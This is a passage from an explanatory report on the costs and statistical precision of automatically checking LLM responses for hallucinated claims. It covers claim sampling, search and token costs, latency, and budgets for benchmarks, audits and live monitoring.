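Errors in one response tend to occur together, which makes the estimate less precise. A developer therefore gets a more precise estimate from a fixed number of checks by spreading them over many responses. If the correlation between errors in the same response is 0.2, checking five claims in each of 300 responses gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. Checking all 34 claims in each of 44 responses requires about the same number of verdicts but gives a standard error of about 1.7 points. HalluHard's estimates are probably less precise than 300 separate responses would allow, because its responses come in conversations of three and models sometimes repeat an incorrect reference in a later turn.

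Sampling five claims from every response also gives short and long responses equal weight in the average error rate. Suppose one response makes ten claims, all true, and another makes 100 claims, 20 of them false. The sampled error rate would be 10% on average, while the rate over all 110 claims is 18%. A developer who wants the rate over all claims has to weight each response by its number of claims.

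Sampling claims doesn't reduce the work of extraction, because the metric has to extract the full list before sampling from it. For VeriScore, checking five claims would reduce the number of calls from 45 to about 17 and the number of searches from 34 to five. The sample also can't include any claim that the extractor missed.

### Will falling prices solve the problem?

At late-2026 prices, checking every claim in a 465-word response costs fifty cents with one of the strongest models available and four cents with a small model. Sansford and colleagues' 2024 complaint that hallucination metrics were often too expensive to use in practice is therefore hard to maintain for a single response. Yotta Labs reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost half as much as the models they replaced. When the metric already has a source, a small checker such as MiniCheck costs even less.

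Still, developers who always want the best judge have not seen prices fall steadily, since GPT-6 Astra launched at twice the price of OpenAI's previous flagship. The cost of a check also depends on how many tokens it uses, and better models can find more claims to check. When Wang and colleagues ran VeriScore with GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, the number of claims per response rose from 34 to 53 and the number of tokens rose by 73%. At Astra's prices, that increase raises the cost of a check from 50 cents to 87.

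The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response. ElementCheck found about 30 pairs of entities in responses of 150 to 300 words and 142 in those of more than 800. It could check a larger share of the sentences whole in the longer responses, which slows the growth in computation but doesn't stop it.

Full-text evidence has a larger effect on cost. If a checker read five complete web pages of 7,054 words each for each of 34 claims, it would process about 1.2 million words, or roughly 1.6 million tokens, which would cost $16 with Astra. Limiting the evidence to 1,500 words per claim, as HalluHard does, reduces the cost to about 70 cents. Selecting passages therefore saves more than any recent price cut, but it may leave out the sentence that settles the claim.

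Even small costs per response add up when monitoring is continuous. A service that produces a million 465-word responses a day would pay about $38,000 a day to check them all with VeriScore and GPT-6 Luna. Nearly $34,000 of that would go to searches, and using a cheaper model would not reduce that amount. CostBench lists search rates as low as $0.30 per thousand for the largest customers, but even at that rate the searches would cost about $10,000 a day. With Astra, the full check would cost nearly $500,000 a day at the standard search price.

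Waiting time is a separate constraint. VeriFastScore takes 23 seconds, which is fast for a metric that searches the web, but Rajendhran and colleagues consider it poorly suited to uses that need immediate feedback. Running calls in parallel can shorten the wait, but a second search can't begin until the first has failed to settle the claim.

Falling prices have therefore largely solved the cost problem for individual documents and for checks against a source that is already available. Cost is still a problem for services that need to search the web about every claim in every response.

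### Budgets for benchmarks, audits and live use

A developer who wants to compare models should spend the money on a good judge and many responses, and check only a few claims in each response. The results aren't urgent, so the developer can also use batch processing, which OpenAI offers for Astra at half the standard price. It would make sense to check every claim in a small subset of the responses, to find out whether checking only a few misses a particular kind of error.

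An audit of a legal filing or a medical report has to find the errors in that particular document, so a sample of five claims is inadequate. Even $16 for complete web pages is little compared with the cost of an expert's time, since two people needed around ten hours to check about 120 claims in HalluHard. The auditor should pay for full text, a second search when the first is inconclusive, and human review of any unresolved claims. Skipping searches when a model's confidence is high would save a few cents and could miss the most plausible errors.

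For live use, the cheapest sensible arrangement is to have a small model check every response against its source documents. The service can reserve web searches for claims where a mistake would do the most damage, such as doses, deadlines and sums of money, and tell users which claims it has not checked. It can track its overall error rate separately by fully checking 300 random responses a day, which would cost about $150 with Astra.
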